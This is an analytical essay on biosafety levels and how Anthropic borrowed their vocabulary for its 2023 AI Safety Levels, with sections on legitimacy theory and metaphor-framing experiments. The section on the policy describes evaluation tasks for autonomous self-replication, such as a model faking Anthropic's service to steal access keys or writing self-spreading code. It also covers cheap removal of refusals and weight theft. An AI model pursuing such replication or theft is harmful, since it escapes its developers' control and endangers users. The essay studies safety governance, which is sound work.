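# Biosafety level vocabulary as a source of legitimacy for AI safety frameworks

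## What biosafety levels are and what stands behind them

A biosafety level (BSL) is a set of laboratory practices, safety equipment and building features for work with infectious agents. The four levels run from BSL-1, for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, to BSL-4, for viruses such as Ebola. The United States defines them in a government manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first published in 1984. The AI company Anthropic named its "AI Safety Levels" after this scheme in September 2023.

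### The four levels

A laboratory's biosafety level depends mainly on how easily an agent infects people, how severe the disease is, how it spreads and what the laboratory does with the agent, according to a CDC training course for laboratory staff. Each level adds controls to those of the level below.

The course's example for BSL-1 is a harmless strain of *E. coli*. Staff work at an open bench with a sink in the room. They wear coats and gloves as needed, wash their hands, keep food and drink out, and disinfect surfaces.

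The example for BSL-2 is *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common bacterium that can infect skin and wounds. Agents at this level enter the body through cuts, the mouth or the lining of the eyes and nose, and most of the added controls address those routes. *Summary of Recommended Biosafety Levels for Infectious Agents*, North Dakota State University's copy of the manual's 2009 chart, lists limited access, biohazard signs and precautions with needles and other sharps. Workers use a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that protects them, for anything likely to splash or create a fine spray. The laboratory also needs access to an autoclave, which sterilises waste with pressurised steam.

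BSL-3 adds precautions for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them. CDC's example is *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Staff open live material only inside a cabinet and wear respirators when the work requires them. The building also helps with containment at this level. Two self-closing doors in a row separate the laboratory from the corridor, and the ventilation draws air inward without recirculating it. The current edition of the manual also clarifies the annual testing of the facility, according to *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), prepared by a committee of the biosafety association ABSA International.

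BSL-4 is for dangerous and exotic agents such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses. Workers either handle the agent inside a gas-tight cabinet or wear a full-body suit with its own air supply, pressurized so that air flows out through any tear. They change clothes on the way in and shower on the way out. ABSA International's summary also describes airlocks, a sealed inner shell of walls, floor and ceiling, and daily inspections of the containment and life-support systems. An agent can also be assigned to BSL-4 because too little is known about it. On the 2009 chart, a close relative of a BSL-4 agent stays at BSL-4 until there is enough data to reassign it.

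### Where the levels came from

The scheme grew out of a history of infections among laboratory workers. The fifth edition of the CDC and NIH manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2009), describes that history. Across four studies, Pike and Sulkin identified 4,079 laboratory-acquired infections and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978. Arnold Wedum, who directed safety at the US Army's biological research laboratories at Fort Detrick from 1944 to 1969, laid much of the groundwork for assessing and controlling the risk.

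In 1974 CDC sorted human pathogens into four classes by how they spread and how severe a disease they cause, with a fifth class for certain foreign animal diseases. The same year, NIH published safety standards that set three levels of containment for work with tumour viruses. Its 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA, then a new way of splicing genes, set four levels. The 1984 manual drew on all of these and added notes on particular microbes that had infected laboratory staff. CDC (2020) announced the sixth and current edition in November 2020.

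CDC's 1974 report used numbers to grade microbes, while the 1976 guidelines used them to grade containment. Both kinds of grading are still in use, and people still confuse them.

### How a laboratory picks a level

A microbe is now assigned a "risk group", also numbered 1 to 4, based on how dangerous it is to a person and to the community, and whether treatment exists. The biosafety level describes the room, the equipment and the way people work. Lab Manager, a trade publication, notes that a risk group doesn't by itself determine how a laboratory must operate, and that the World Health Organization (WHO) has warned of confusion from treating the two scales as equivalent. Somebody still has to decide which biosafety level the work needs, though a Risk Group 3 agent often ends up in a BSL-3 laboratory.

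A laboratory chooses the level through a risk assessment, which the sixth edition sets out in six steps. The laboratory first identifies the hazards of the agent, then those of the procedure. It then picks a level and any extra precautions. Before work begins, it reviews the plan with a biosafety professional, an outside expert or the institution's biosafety committee. It then checks that staff are competent, and it keeps the assessment under review.

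West Nile virus shows why the second step matters. The sixth edition recommends BSL-2 for it, as ABSA International reports, but a laboratory that works with very concentrated virus or uses a procedure that creates an aerosol has to make a separate assessment. The BSL-3 recommendation for one strain of tick-borne encephalitis virus assumes that the staff at risk are vaccinated. A draft of the fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* also lists staff competence, along with the agent and the procedure, as an influence on the actual risk.

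The biosafety level on a laboratory's door results from a local judgement about a particular piece of work. The manual provides a starting point and a vocabulary for that judgement, but its editors concede in the foreword that no single document could cover all the combinations of risk and precaution.

### Advice, funding conditions and law

The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes the manual as an "advisory document" that its editors do not intend as regulation, although they recognise that some people may use it that way. The 2009 foreword also stated that legislation and regulation had made compliance mandatory in some circumstances. A laboratory can therefore be legally required to follow the manual, but the requirement comes from a separate rule that refers to it.

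NIH (2026) describes the NIH Guidelines, which descend from the 1976 document, as "a term and condition of award" for the institutions it supports that do research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (roughly, genetic engineering). According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, if an organisation receives NIH support for such work, the Guidelines apply to all its projects of that kind, including those that NIH does not fund.

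An institution must register a biosafety committee with NIH and update the details every year. The committee needs NIH's approval before it lowers the containment level for any project. Institutions must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations within thirty days, and must tell NIH immediately about a clear exposure at BSL-2 or a potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4. These rules don't cover private companies that take no NIH money, or work with an unmodified pathogen, however dangerous, if it involves no engineered genetic material.

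NIH wants to close the second of these gaps. In August 2026 it published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines and cover biomedical laboratory research with biohazards generally, including natural pathogens. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH asked the public what gaps in oversight remain and how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund. By asking the second question, NIH in effect acknowledges that the new policy would not bind those institutions either. Comments closed on October 19, 2026, and under the draft the new rules would take effect six months after the final text is published.

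The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and the US Department of Agriculture run together under legislation from 2002, adds legal requirements enforced by inspectors. It covers a fixed list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants, including Ebola virus, anthrax and ricin. An organisation that wants to hold one must register, name everyone who will have access, describe the work and the rooms, and pass a site inspection before it receives a certificate. The FBI runs a records check on each person, which expires after three years. If an organisation breaks the rules, the programme can suspend or revoke its registration, refer it for possible fines or notify the FBI of a possible crime.

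At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had approved access. Of those organisations, 181 had approval to work at BSL-3 and 8 at BSL-4. Inspectors made 196 inspections that year. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations, but it referred 14 matters to the FBI.

| Source of the rule | Legal status | Who it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMBL | Advice | Nobody, unless another rule adopts it | Depends on that other rule |
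| NIH Guidelines | Condition of funding | Institutions with NIH support for genetic engineering work | The institution's own committee, which reports to NIH |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Law | Anyone in the US who holds a listed agent or toxin | Federal inspectors, with FBI checks on staff |

### How much the label guarantees

By itself, the label "BSL-3" describes the kind of precautions a laboratory intends to follow. It is not a certificate, nor does it prove that a government inspector has ever visited.

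Federal select agent inspections depend on which agent a laboratory handles, and work with listed agents takes place at more than one biosafety level. In 2024, 65 organisations had approval for select agent work at BSL-2, all of them subject to registration, inspection and FBI checks. *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, CDC's own teaching example of a BSL-3 microbe, is not on the list that was in force at the end of that year, so a BSL-3 laboratory that handles only tuberculosis falls outside the select agent scheme. The NIH Guidelines do not cover it either if it does no genetic engineering, or if its institution takes no NIH money for such work. Workplace safety law, state rules or an accreditation body's requirements might apply, but the biosafety level does not itself trigger any of them. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, uses the term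 "grey zone" for actors with little biosafety capacity of any kind, such as under-resourced laboratories and hobbyists.

A layperson probably assumes that a biosafety level is backed by inspection, and BSL-4 comes closest to fitting that assumption. Ebola, Marburg, Lassa and several other viruses that require BSL-4 laboratories are select agents, so in the United States BSL-4 and the inspected regime largely coincide. Even there, inspection has had weaknesses. CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, an internal review of the agency's part in the select agent programme, recorded complaints from some regulated organisations that inspectors varied in skills and approach.

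The evidence that the levels work is weaker than their standing suggests. Pike and Sulkin acknowledged that their count of 4,079 infections was too low, because many laboratories did not report cases or look for infections without symptoms. In more than 80% of the infections reported before 1978, nobody could identify a distinct accident or exposure. Investigators could usually establish only that the person had worked with the microbe or been near someone who did. Harding and Byers later searched worldwide for cases from the next twenty years and found 1,267 infections with symptoms and 22 deaths. Again, only a small number of the infections could be traced to a specific incident.

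That looks like a large fall, and Harding and Byers suggested that better containment equipment, engineering controls and safety training may have contributed. But nobody knew how many people were at risk or how many infections went unreported, and CDC and NIH concede that the true incidence is hard to determine with certainty. Without a rate, it is also hard to say how much protection a laboratory gains by moving from one level to the next.

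The levels still have a basis in evidence. Investigators know that most handling of liquid cultures produces droplets and aerosols, and that small particles drift through a room and lodge in the lungs. They have also learned from individual outbreaks. In one clinical laboratory, a staff member accidentally grew *Brucella melitensis*, a bacterium that spreads through the air, on an open bench, and 8 of the 26 employees became infected. Cases like this are good reason to do such work in a cabinet. They support individual controls through a known mechanism, but they don't provide a measured success rate for BSL-2 or BSL-3 as a whole.

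The best current numbers come from the Federal Select Agent Program, the part of the system that is legally binding. Registered organisations filed 273 reports of releases in 2024, counting exposures of workers as well as escapes from primary containment. None led to illness. The program also reports no deaths among laboratory workers since it began in 2003, and no known illness among the general public, from work with select agents in regulated laboratories. This is a good record, although it depends on organisations reporting their own accidents and covers only the listed agents, which do not include the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

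### How the term became familiar

Biosafety levels were somewhat known to the public well before 2020, mostly through BSL-4. Richard Preston's bestseller *The Hot Zone* (1994) followed army scientists in pressurised suits dealing with an Ebola-type virus among monkeys in Virginia. The film *Outbreak* (1995) showed its audience the levels in an army laboratory. News coverage was less flattering, as in June 2014, when CDC disclosed that dozens of its staff might have come into contact with live anthrax after one of its BSL-3 laboratories sent out samples that it had failed to inactivate properly.

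COVID-19 then put the term into general news coverage. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where the first known cases appeared, housed mainland China's first BSL-4 laboratory, and reporters covering the theory that the virus had escaped from a laboratory had to explain what BSL-4 meant. In April 2020 Josh Rogin reported in *The Washington Post* that US diplomats had visited the institute in 2018 and sent cables home about a shortage of trained staff to run the BSL-4 facility safely. A few months later Shi Zhengli, who led the institute's bat coronavirus research, told the journal *Science* that her group did its coronavirus work in BSL-2 and BSL-3 laboratories. Critics argued that BSL-2 was too weak for viruses related to SARS. Whether a laboratory had picked the right level, until then mostly a matter for biosafety committees, became a subject of public debate.

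The origin of the COVID-19 virus was still in dispute in June 2023, when the US government published a declassified summary showing that its intelligence agencies were divided over it. By then, readers who had followed the story would have known that biosafety levels run up to four, the strictest, but they would have met the term mainly in stories about whether a pandemic virus had escaped from a laboratory. Little of that coverage dealt with who inspects such laboratories. The American rules on select agents do not apply to a laboratory in Wuhan, which uses the same biosafety label but answers to Chinese authorities.

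## Theory and experiments on how borrowed terms persuade

Research from before 2023 suggests what a borrowed safety label might do. Sociologists had a theory of why outsiders trust organisations that use familiar names and procedures, and it predicts a real benefit to the organisation that borrows the label. Psychologists and communication researchers had run experiments on whether a metaphor changes what people think about a policy. These mostly found small effects, and some found none.

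### Three kinds of legitimacy

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), a review of research on organisations, treats legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are proper by the standards of its society. It distinguishes three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, and moral legitimacy on its approval of the organisation's conduct. Cognitive legitimacy exists when people can easily make sense of an organisation or take it for granted.

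A company that makes home batteries might grade them from Fire Rating 1 to Fire Rating 4, in imitation of the fire ratings on doors. A landlord might welcome the ratings because they lower the insurance premium, which is pragmatic legitimacy. A fire officer might approve because the company seems to be doing the right thing about fires, which is moral legitimacy. A building inspector might recognise the format, know roughly what Rating 3 means, and never ask who decided on four ratings, which is cognitive legitimacy. A borrowed name seems best able to provide this third kind.

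A person can understand a label without accepting it, although Suchman puts both under the cognitive heading. The inspector may see that Rating 3 is meant to be safer than Rating 2 and still doubt the company's tests. Evidence that policymakers understood a label therefore doesn't show that they believed it.

More recent research looks at how individuals judge legitimacy. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler et al., 2026) describes legitimacy as a perception that comes from both individual and collective judgements. An inspector who privately doubts the fire ratings might go along with them because every other inspector seems to.

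### Why form and practice drift apart

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations adopt familiar departments, procedures and job titles both to coordinate their work, which was the usual explanation in the 1970s, and because society already regards them as the proper way to do things. An organisation with the expected parts gains trust, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not those parts improve its work.

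Vocabulary is a large part of Meyer and Rowan's argument. "Affixing the right labels to activities can change them into valuable services," they wrote. If a manager says that the engineers will solve a problem, listeners are satisfied without knowing who the engineers are or what they will do. An organisation with a unique structure has no such ready explanation, and critics can more easily call it negligent. In one example about safety, a firm needs no-smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. Meyer and Rowan also noted that a form can start in one narrow setting and spread to others, as the battery company's ratings do.

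A general form often fits particular work badly, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected organisations to let daily practice diverge from the form, which they called decoupling, and to minimise inspection. They also expected outsiders to cooperate. Accrediting agencies, boards and government bodies often accept credentials at face value because this is more stable than constant checking.

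At the battery company, the ratings would appear on every box, but the test behind Rating 3 would differ between factories and no outside laboratory would repeat it. This could happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan held that the good faith in such organisations is in no way fraudulent and may even bring out people's best efforts. An engineer who believes in the ratings might test more carefully because of them.

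Meyer and Rowan thought this was most likely where outsiders find results hard to judge, as with schools. Home batteries fit poorly, because buyers would eventually notice if the batteries caught fire. AI safety frameworks seem to fit well, because outsiders have much less evidence for judging a safeguard against a catastrophe that has never happened. But Meyer and Rowan were proposing a theory for others to test. It gives a reason to check whether an AI company's practice matches its label, but it isn't evidence of a mismatch.

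### The beast and the virus

It is easier to test whether a single borrowed word changes anyone's mind. In the best-known experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison and asked what the city should do. Half the participants read a version that called crime a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read a version with the same crime figures that called it a virus infecting the city.

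The researchers had first asked 28 people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus. People wanted to hunt the beast and kill or cage it, and to trace the virus to its source and stop it spreading. Readers of the crime report proposed similar solutions for crime. Among 485 students, 74% of those who read that crime was a beast favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, against 56% of those who read that it was a virus. The rest favoured social reform. Only 3% named the metaphor as an influence, and most of the others pointed to the statistics.

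Four more experiments, run online, narrowed down the cause. One word in the opening sentence was enough to produce a similar gap. The gap disappeared when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, so the word had to describe crime to have any effect. The metaphor also changed which aspect of the problem people wanted to investigate, but it had no such effect when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how readers take in what follows. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reported a second set of studies, in which the metaphor affected even people who could not remember it afterwards.

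If these results carry over, a biosafety label on an AI framework should have a good chance of influencing readers, because they see the name first. They would read the rest with laboratory containment in mind and lean towards rules of that type, though most would deny that the name had influenced them.

### The replication dispute

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that earlier studies had compared two metaphors with each other but not with plain language. They added a version that called crime simply "a problem". They also wrote versions without the report's other figurative phrases, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", in case these also influenced readers. In two of their four experiments, they asked people for their policy preferences both before and after reading.

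The first experiment, in Dutch, had 253 participants after exclusions. The next two, in the United States, had 259 and 252. The team calculated that detecting a small effect would require at least 967 people, so the fourth had 1,026. The choice of word made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. In both experiments that measured preferences beforehand, people moved towards enforcement after reading about crime, whichever word the text used.

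Thibodeau and Boroditsky, the original researchers, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). Participants in the disputed studies had ranked five measures against crime, including neighbourhood watch programmes, which both teams had counted as enforcement. In 2011, raters had placed these programmes at 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but in 2014 a new group of 242 raters put them at 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted the programmes as reform, they found a gap of about five percentage points in the expected direction, both in the relevant data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment and in a new experiment of their own with 526 people.

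This is a reasonable correction, but the result depends heavily on it. Under the old classification, the combined data pointed in the opposite direction, with the virus readers seeming keener on enforcement. Even under the new one, the raw difference between 34% and 30% is not statistically significant among 876 people. The difference passed the usual threshold for significance in a model that also accounted for readers' sex, age and politics.

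Their second new experiment is better evidence because it dropped the ambiguous option and let participants choose only between street patrols and education reform. The gap was about eight points, less than half the gap they found among students in 2011.

| Experiment | People compared | Where the metaphor appeared | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, no. 1 | 485 | Throughout the report | 74% | 56% |
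| 2011, no. 2 | 253 | One word, first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, no. 3 | 236 | Only in a task before the report | 64% | 65% |
| 2011, no. 4 (what to investigate) | 178 | One word, first sentence | 40% | 22% |
| 2011, no. 5 (what to investigate) | 172 | One word, last sentence | 31% | 36% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, no. 4 | 697 | One word, first sentence | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, combined data, new classification | 876 | One word, first sentence | 34% | 30% |
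| 2015, no. 2 | 521 | One word, first sentence | 61% | 53% |

### The average effect

Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with a total of 34,783 participants. Each study compared a metaphorical political message with a plain one, so the four experiments from 2014 qualified but the 2011 crime experiments did not. On average, the metaphor moved people 0.11 standard deviations in the direction it implied, a small effect.

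The average covers both metaphorical words and metaphorical concepts, which had different effects. Studies that changed only the wording, for example by describing a debate in the language of battle, found an average effect of 0.04. With an effect of that size, about 52% of people who read the metaphor would score above the average reader of the plain version, compared with 50% if the metaphor had no effect. Other studies organised a whole message around a metaphorical idea, such as an election as a military campaign, with or without military words. Their average effect was 0.22, which corresponds to about 59%. Part of that larger effect may come from the content, since a news story about campaign tactics also gives readers different information from a story about policy.

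The name "safety level" is wording, but the series of levels with increasingly strict containment is a concept that a legislator could borrow without mentioning biosafety. Based on these figures, the concept should persuade more than the name does.

Brugman and colleagues also separated effects on beliefs from effects on attitudes, such as support for a policy. In the studies that changed only the wording, often with several metaphorical expressions in one message, the average effect was 0.27 on beliefs, though with wide uncertainty, and only 0.03 on attitudes. A borrowed safety term might therefore do more to make people assume that somebody inspects the safeguards than to make them want a particular law. All these averages may be somewhat too high, because journal articles reported larger effects than dissertations and conference papers (0.13 against 0.05), although that difference narrowly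 missed statistical significance.

Metaphors may also work well under some conditions even if their average effect is small. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, pooled older studies and found a correlation of only 0.07 between metaphor use and attitude change. It rose to 0.42 when the message used a single fresh metaphor, early on, for a subject the audience already knew. A biosafety name for an AI framework was fresh in 2023 and came early, but few people knew the subject, which suggests the name should have been fairly weak. Steen and colleagues raised nearly the opposite possibility, that a metaphor matters only when readers need it to understand the subject, and that crime is too familiar for that. In that case, the biosafety name could have been strong. The crime experiments can't settle this because they never varied the subject.

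### Names and analogies for AI

Experiments on AI have mostly looked at names for systems. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Langer and colleagues (2022) varied the term for an automated decision-making system in two studies, with 397 and 622 people. The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. These studies are closer to the present question than the work on crime in Addison because they measured trust. But "algorithm" and "AI" are ordinary names for such systems, and neither borrows the reputation of another field's safety rules.

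*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe et al., 2020) reports an experiment in which 260 people worked with a chat agent that a human secretly operated. The agent was introduced through metaphors that suggested more or less competence, and people rated it higher when the metaphor had suggested less competence. In a separate study, people who had not yet used a system were more drawn to one whose metaphor suggested high competence. An impressive name can therefore attract users and then disappoint them. A safety label may never disappoint people in this way, because most people who read about a safeguard have no chance to try it.

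*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors and Why They Matter for Policy*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2023), is the main survey of how analogies influence law. It lists 55 analogies for AI and describes five stages at which an analogy can matter, from the development of a technology to the decisions of legislators and courts. It also discusses cases in internet and AI law where the choice of analogy affected the outcome, and warns against using analogies without reflection. These cases show that an analogy can shape rules, but not how often this happens, because a survey of this kind selects cases where the analogy mattered.

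### An earlier proposal to borrow from biosafety

The idea that AI researchers could learn from biosafety predates Anthropic's levels by several years. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) considered how researchers studying fake video, audio and text should publish work that others could misuse. They looked for useful practices in biosafety, information security and the ethics boards that review research on human subjects.

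They listed seven components of biosafety: procedures, a laboratory safety officer, training, building design, audits, the safety levels, and an outside organisation, such as the CDC, that defines the levels. They suggested that machine learning might copy several of these, including the levels and the body that defines them. One of their options for publication was a set of "release safety levels". A person or organisation would apply for recognition as safe, undergo an audit, and then gain access to all research at a given level. A release safety level would describe who may receive the research, whereas a biosafety level describes the precautions for the work.

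Ovadya and Whittlestone's list of seven components is useful for checking what later frameworks borrow from biosafety. The levels are only one component, and two others, the audits and the body that defines the levels, give outsiders some control over the system. A company that adopts the levels but defines and audits them itself leaves out that outside control. Ovadya and Whittlestone also made biosafety sound tidier than it is. They treated a microbe's risk group and a laboratory's safety level as one scale, and they listed audits as a standard component, although a biosafety level doesn't by itself require inspection.

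They qualified the comparison, warning that other fields may not apply their own rules consistently and that those rules may not do more good than harm. They had not investigated either question. They also described a "slow drip problem," in which research advances so gradually that it is hard to say where the dangerous part begins. Any scheme with numbered levels has to draw lines somewhere in that gradual progress. They proposed biosafety as a source of working practices and did not discuss whether its vocabulary would make AI rules more credible.

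### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of biosafety wording in an AI safety framework. Researchers could run a simple test by giving two groups the same framework, named "AI Safety Level 3" with a sentence about biosafety for one group, and given a plain name such as "Tier 3" for the other. They could then ask both groups what the framework requires, how far they trust the company, whether they think an outside body inspects it, and what law they would support. Comparing the answers would show separately whether the wording affects what people understand, what they believe, and what law they support.

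The existing studies are a limited substitute. They make it plausible that a name could shift what some readers assume, probably by a small amount and without their noticing. The crime experiments didn't test whether a metaphor helped people understand anything or made the speaker more credible. Their participants were students and members of online panels who read one paragraph once. A legislator's adviser may work on a bill for months, with lawyers and lobbyists scrutinizing every term. That could weaken the effect of a name or make the name part of everyone's vocabulary, and a five-minute survey can't show which.

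## September 2023: Anthropic names its AI Safety Levels after biosafety levels

Anthropic brought biosafety vocabulary into company policy on September 19, 2023, when it published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). An RSP is a developer's public promise to test its models for dangerous abilities and to hold back when its safeguards aren't good enough. Anthropic (2023) built its policy around "AI safety levels (ASL)", which it described as "modeled loosely after the US government's biosafety level (BSL) standards". The policy linked to Wikipedia's article on those standards rather than to the government manual.

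The policy covers only catastrophes, by which Anthropic meant disasters that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The levels do not cover misinformation or bias.

### The levels as first defined

ASL-1 is for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a language model from 2018 or a program that only plays chess. They need no special measures.

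ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful to an attacker. For instance, a model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine couldn't find, but too unreliably to help in practice. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its current model, at ASL-2 and thought that other companies' leading models probably belonged there too. The ASL-2 measures overlapped heavily with promises Anthropic and other companies made to the White House in July 2023. They included training models to refuse harmful requests, publishing a description of each significant new model, and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model.

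A model reached ASL-3 if it either substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already made possible, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep going without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as passing half of a set of test tasks, where one success in ten tries counted as a pass. The policy gave five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert between two and eight hours. One required the model to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys, and another required it to write a program that spreads between poorly protected computers.

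The definition of ASL-3 also covered any model that could gain these abilities through extra work costing less than 1% of the cost of its original training. Anthropic expected that a thief could remove a model's trained refusals for less than that, so training a model to refuse to help with a weapon would not keep it out of ASL-3.

For ASL-3 models, Anthropic promised security strong enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. It would release such a model only if leading experts failed to get seriously useful help from it after dozens of hours of trying on each dangerous subject. Anthropic would also scan automatically for misuse and keep records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.

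Anthropic did not define ASL-4, but promised to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model. It guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of risk in a field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, survive and copy itself in the real world, or greatly speed up a hostile AI programme. It warned that its guesses about higher levels would probably differ greatly from the final version.

A model's level could also go down, for example from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against biological attack improved, much as a microbe's risk group partly depends on whether a treatment exists. Anthropic made one exception to prevent a race to the bottom. It would not treat the existence of another company's dangerous language model as a reason to lower the level of its own.

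### One name for two things

Anthropic explained in a footnote that "ASL-3", like "BSL-3", referred primarily to a set of safety measures, but that it was convenient to call a model "an ASL-3 model" if it needed those measures. The main text mostly follows the second usage and defines ASL-2 and ASL-3 as kinds of model. Anthropic did the same in its announcement, where every level "refers to systems" with certain abilities.

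Biosafety specialists have long dealt with a similar confusion between a microbe's risk group and a laboratory's biosafety level. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conflated the two when he explained the name in 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described biosafety levels as a measure of "how dangerous various pathogens are", which is closer to the definition of a risk group. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had already defined AI Safety Levels as sets of safeguards.

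In September 2023, "ASL-3" could refer to either a model or a set of safeguards. The label is a warning about what the model can do when it refers to a model, but it could sound reassuring when it refers to safeguards.

### From test to pause

The policy worked as follows for a model that might be approaching ASL-3.

1. Anthropic would test the model each time its "effective compute" had grown fourfold, even if training was still under way. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in methods. Anthropic would also test every three months, in case new tools or further training had made an existing model more capable.
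2. If the model reached the threshold on these tests, Anthropic would check whether the ASL-3 security measures were ready. If they were, it would make sure they were switched on and continue training.
3. If they were not ready, it would pause training and study the model. Training could resume once the measures were in place, or if staff concluded that the test had been too cautious and replaced it with a better one.
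4. Before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff, it would also have to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard.

Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, larger than the fourfold gap between tests. Suppose a model would first trigger the test at 10 units of effective compute and become dangerous at about 60. A model tested at 9 units would not trigger it, but the next test would come at 36, still well short of 60. The margin holds only if Anthropic has set the threshold correctly, and it acknowledged that nobody could yet put a firm upper limit on what a model can do.

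Anthropic also planned for cases where the margin failed. If a model had reached the next level during training, staff would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them. If a model already on sale proved more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks among existing uses.

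Anthropic therefore promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to build them before it could meet the matching safety standard. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's reply to the British government ahead of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic dropped that commitment in 2026.

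Even in 2023 the promise had limits. Anthropic ran the tests and judged whether a worrying result was a false alarm. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged the conflict of interest in VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*, saying that a company which both releases and tests its models faces "a temptation to make the tests too easy". Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic could also loosen the policy substantially, in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe.

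### What Anthropic took from biosafety and what it left

| Feature | Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels, September 2023 | Carried over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | BSL-1 to BSL-4 | ASL-1 to ASL-3, with a sketch of ASL-4 | Yes |
| Ordering | Each level adds controls to the one below | Each level adds measures to the one below | Yes |
| Controls matched to hazard | The laboratory assesses the agent and the procedure, then picks a level | Anthropic tests the model, then applies a level | Yes |
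| Look of a standard | Abbreviations and a summary chart | Abbreviations and a summary chart | Yes |
| List of known agents | Named microbes with recommended levels | Descriptions of abilities, many of which no model yet had | No |
| Government manual | CDC and NIH publish it | Anthropic wrote its own | No |
| Outside authorities | NIH and federal inspectors oversee some laboratories | The company's board, trust and responsible officer; some outside security reviews; broader outside audits only in the sketch of ASL-4 | No |
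| Top level | BSL-4 | None | No |

Anthropic pointed out several of these differences itself, in the policy and in the announcement. In the policy, it noted that the highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that exist today, whereas the higher AI levels describe systems that nobody has built. Anthropic compared the result to "building the airplane while flying it". It expected levels beyond ASL-4, and in the announcement it contrasted the "relatively stable BSL system" with its own, which it expected to revise often.

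Anthropic's system has no list of agents, and this difference has the greatest effect on how it works. A laboratory that receives a sample of *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* can look up the recommended precautions, which are based on decades of recorded infections, and can decline the sample if it has no BSL-3 room. An AI developer learns what its model can do only after at least part of the training, and in 2023 it had no record of past catastrophes to consult. Anthropic had to predict the hazard as well as choose the controls, so it needed regular tests, a safety margin and a rule for pausing, none of which came from the biosafety levels.

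A US laboratory also normally chooses its own biosafety level, using a manual that is only advisory, so the lack of an outside authority is a smaller difference than it first appears. But government agencies wrote that manual, and the committee that reviews the laboratory's plans may have to answer to NIH, whereas Anthropic wrote its own framework, ran the assessment and appointed the reviewer.

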